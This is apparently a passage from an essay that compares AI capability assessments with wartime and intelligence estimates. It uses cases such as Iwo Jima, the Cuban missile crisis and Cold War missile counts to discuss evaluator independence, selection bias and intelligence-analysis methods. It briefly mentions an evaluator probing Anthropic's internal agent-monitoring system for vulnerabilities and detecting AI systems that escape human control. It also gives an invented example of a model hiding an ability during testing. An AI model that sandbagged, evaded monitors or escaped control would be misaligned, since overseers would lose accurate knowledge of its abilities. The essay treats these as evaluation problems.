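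Charnock and colleagues look to industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors work on site. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control of their reports, with the developer allowed to remove only sensitive information. This would help prevent developers from changing the findings about their own systems, a problem that wartime staffs did not have because the enemy, such as the Japanese at Iwo Jima, could not edit their estimates.

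### One battle and years of use

After troops took Iwo Jima, they could count the guns and check the pre-battle estimate. Testers of an AI model rarely learn how large their error was, because nobody can count the model's abilities after its release. Users may take years to discover a dangerous ability, and those who find one may not report it. Experiments in which researchers deliberately hide abilities in a model measure the error only for those abilities.

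A battle also tests an estimate once, in one place. A commander might reasonably accept a 1% chance that hidden guns will wreck his landing. But if a model did something dangerous in 1% of its uses, 100 million uses would produce a million dangerous results.

In this respect, AI assessments are more like the broad estimates that American intelligence analysts wrote about the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Smith explains in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that the analysts could never check many of their judgements. If the United States acted on a warning and the event did not happen, they could not tell whether the warning had been wrong or the action had prevented the event. A developer who restricts a model because they cannot rule out a danger may be left with the same doubt.

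### Whether capabilities should come before intentions

An inability argument follows the American doctrine of judging what an opponent can do before guessing what he will do. *From Benchmark to Threat Model Using Capability Trajectories*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for assessing AI this way because an AI system's intent is so ambiguous. For misuse, the number of users is probably a better reason. Among 100 million people, someone is likely to want almost any harm that the model makes possible, so a developer can't rely much on what most of them intend.

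An American intelligence estimate of September 1962 shows the risk of relying on intentions. Kent (1964) writes in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that analysts began work on it when reports showed a steep rise in Soviet military deliveries to Cuba. Kent concedes that it left readers with the impression that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles there. He thinks the analysts doubted this because such a move would not have fit past Soviet conduct. The United States discovered the missiles the following month. A developer who releases a highly capable model because it has behaved well so far makes a similar inference.

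The doctrine applies less well to harm that a model might do on its own initiative. American analysts could not test Soviet leaders in a thousand trial crises, but testers can measure a model's propensity repeatedly, and developers can change it. For example, OpenAI's agents could be far less inclined to attack infrastructure in ChatGPT's usual set-up than in other set-ups. Testers would miss that difference if they measured only capability.

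Judging by capability can also produce overestimates. Smith admits that American intelligence overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would have around 1961. Analysts knew of a successful test in 1957 but had almost no other hard information, so they relied mainly on experts' opinions of how many missiles a country could manufacture. Later estimates of the same force were too low.

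*Overestimation in Intelligence*, published in Modern Diplomacy, quotes the American colonel Irving Heymont, who argued in 1967 that overestimating an enemy is as dangerous as underestimating him. One of his reasons was that an enemy has competing demands on his resources and is unlikely to use a disproportionate share against a single threat. This reason is weaker for AI because, unlike a battalion, which can't hold two positions at once, a model can be copied to work on hacking and chemistry at the same time if someone pays for the computing. Heymont's other reason, that overestimates make worthwhile goals seem to require too much, also applies to AI, since overestimating a model can lead to strict safeguards that deprive security staff of its help.

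### Famous failures and the ordinary record

Apart from Kyushu, the battles in the table are well known, and people study their estimates largely because something went wrong. Smith noticed the same bias in the officials who read his office's work. They were more likely to remember an important estimate that had failed than one that had proved right. Five cases chosen this way can show how estimates fail but not how often they do.

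The record of intelligence estimates looks better in larger samples. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes about 150 reviews of American national estimates between 1955 and 1962, most of which found the main conclusions sound. However, the agencies were largely grading their own work, and Marchio found no standard method for grading. Smith also warned that a score of 95% would mean little because most of the judgements were easy. In his review of the estimates on the Soviet Union, he traced the most important errors to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur".

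*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined more than 1,500 forecasts that one intelligence unit made over about six years. The forecasts were well *calibrated*, meaning that events the analysts called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) used a larger sample and also found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. These studies may overstate the profession's accuracy, since most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). Both studies also cover mainly political forecasts, which are a poor guide to how accurately military staffs counted enemy guns.

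The AI examples are selected too. A scaffold that triples a model's score attracts more attention than one that changes nothing, and researchers may be less likely to publish the second result. Nobody has a representative sample of capability assessments in which the systems' true capabilities are known.

### Intelligence methods applied to AI

A few researchers have borrowed methods from intelligence analysis, though mostly for purposes other than testing a model before release. Bollinger and colleagues, who want to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, recommend two techniques associated with the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer. In a *key assumptions check*, analysts list the beliefs that a judgement depends on and challenge each one. In an *analysis of competing hypotheses*, they compare several explanations against the same evidence and favour the one with the least evidence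 against it. One interviewee found the analogy with human opponents "more restrictive than helpful", because analysts start with a lot of background knowledge about people but none about a rogue AI.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an AI safety paper, comes closest to proposing a key assumptions check for capability assessments. It argues that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, for example that they have considered all the important threats and that a proxy task is a valid substitute for the real one. For METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the list would have included the assumption that OpenAI had not held back a better way of running the model.

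The *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapts ODNI's *ICD 203* to the evaluation of AI systems. *ICD 203* sets standards for American intelligence agencies' own reports, such as keeping information separate from assumptions and judgements. *Before the Action* (2026) instead gives AI models analysts' techniques to help them generate hypotheses.

Testers could use analysis of competing hypotheses to work out why a model scored badly. In this invented example, a model solves only 20% of a set of hacking tasks:

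| Evidence | It lacks the ability | It had too few tokens | It has the ability but does not show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mistakes look natural | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Ten times as many tokens add 1 point | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Training on one worked solution adds 35 points | Mostly inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

Natural-looking mistakes fit all three explanations, so they don't help the testers choose among them, however reassuring they seem. The third explanation has the least evidence against it, but the method can compare only explanations that someone has written down. If the scoring software had been rejecting correct answers because of their format, and training had only taught the model the right format, this table would have led the testers to the wrong conclusion.
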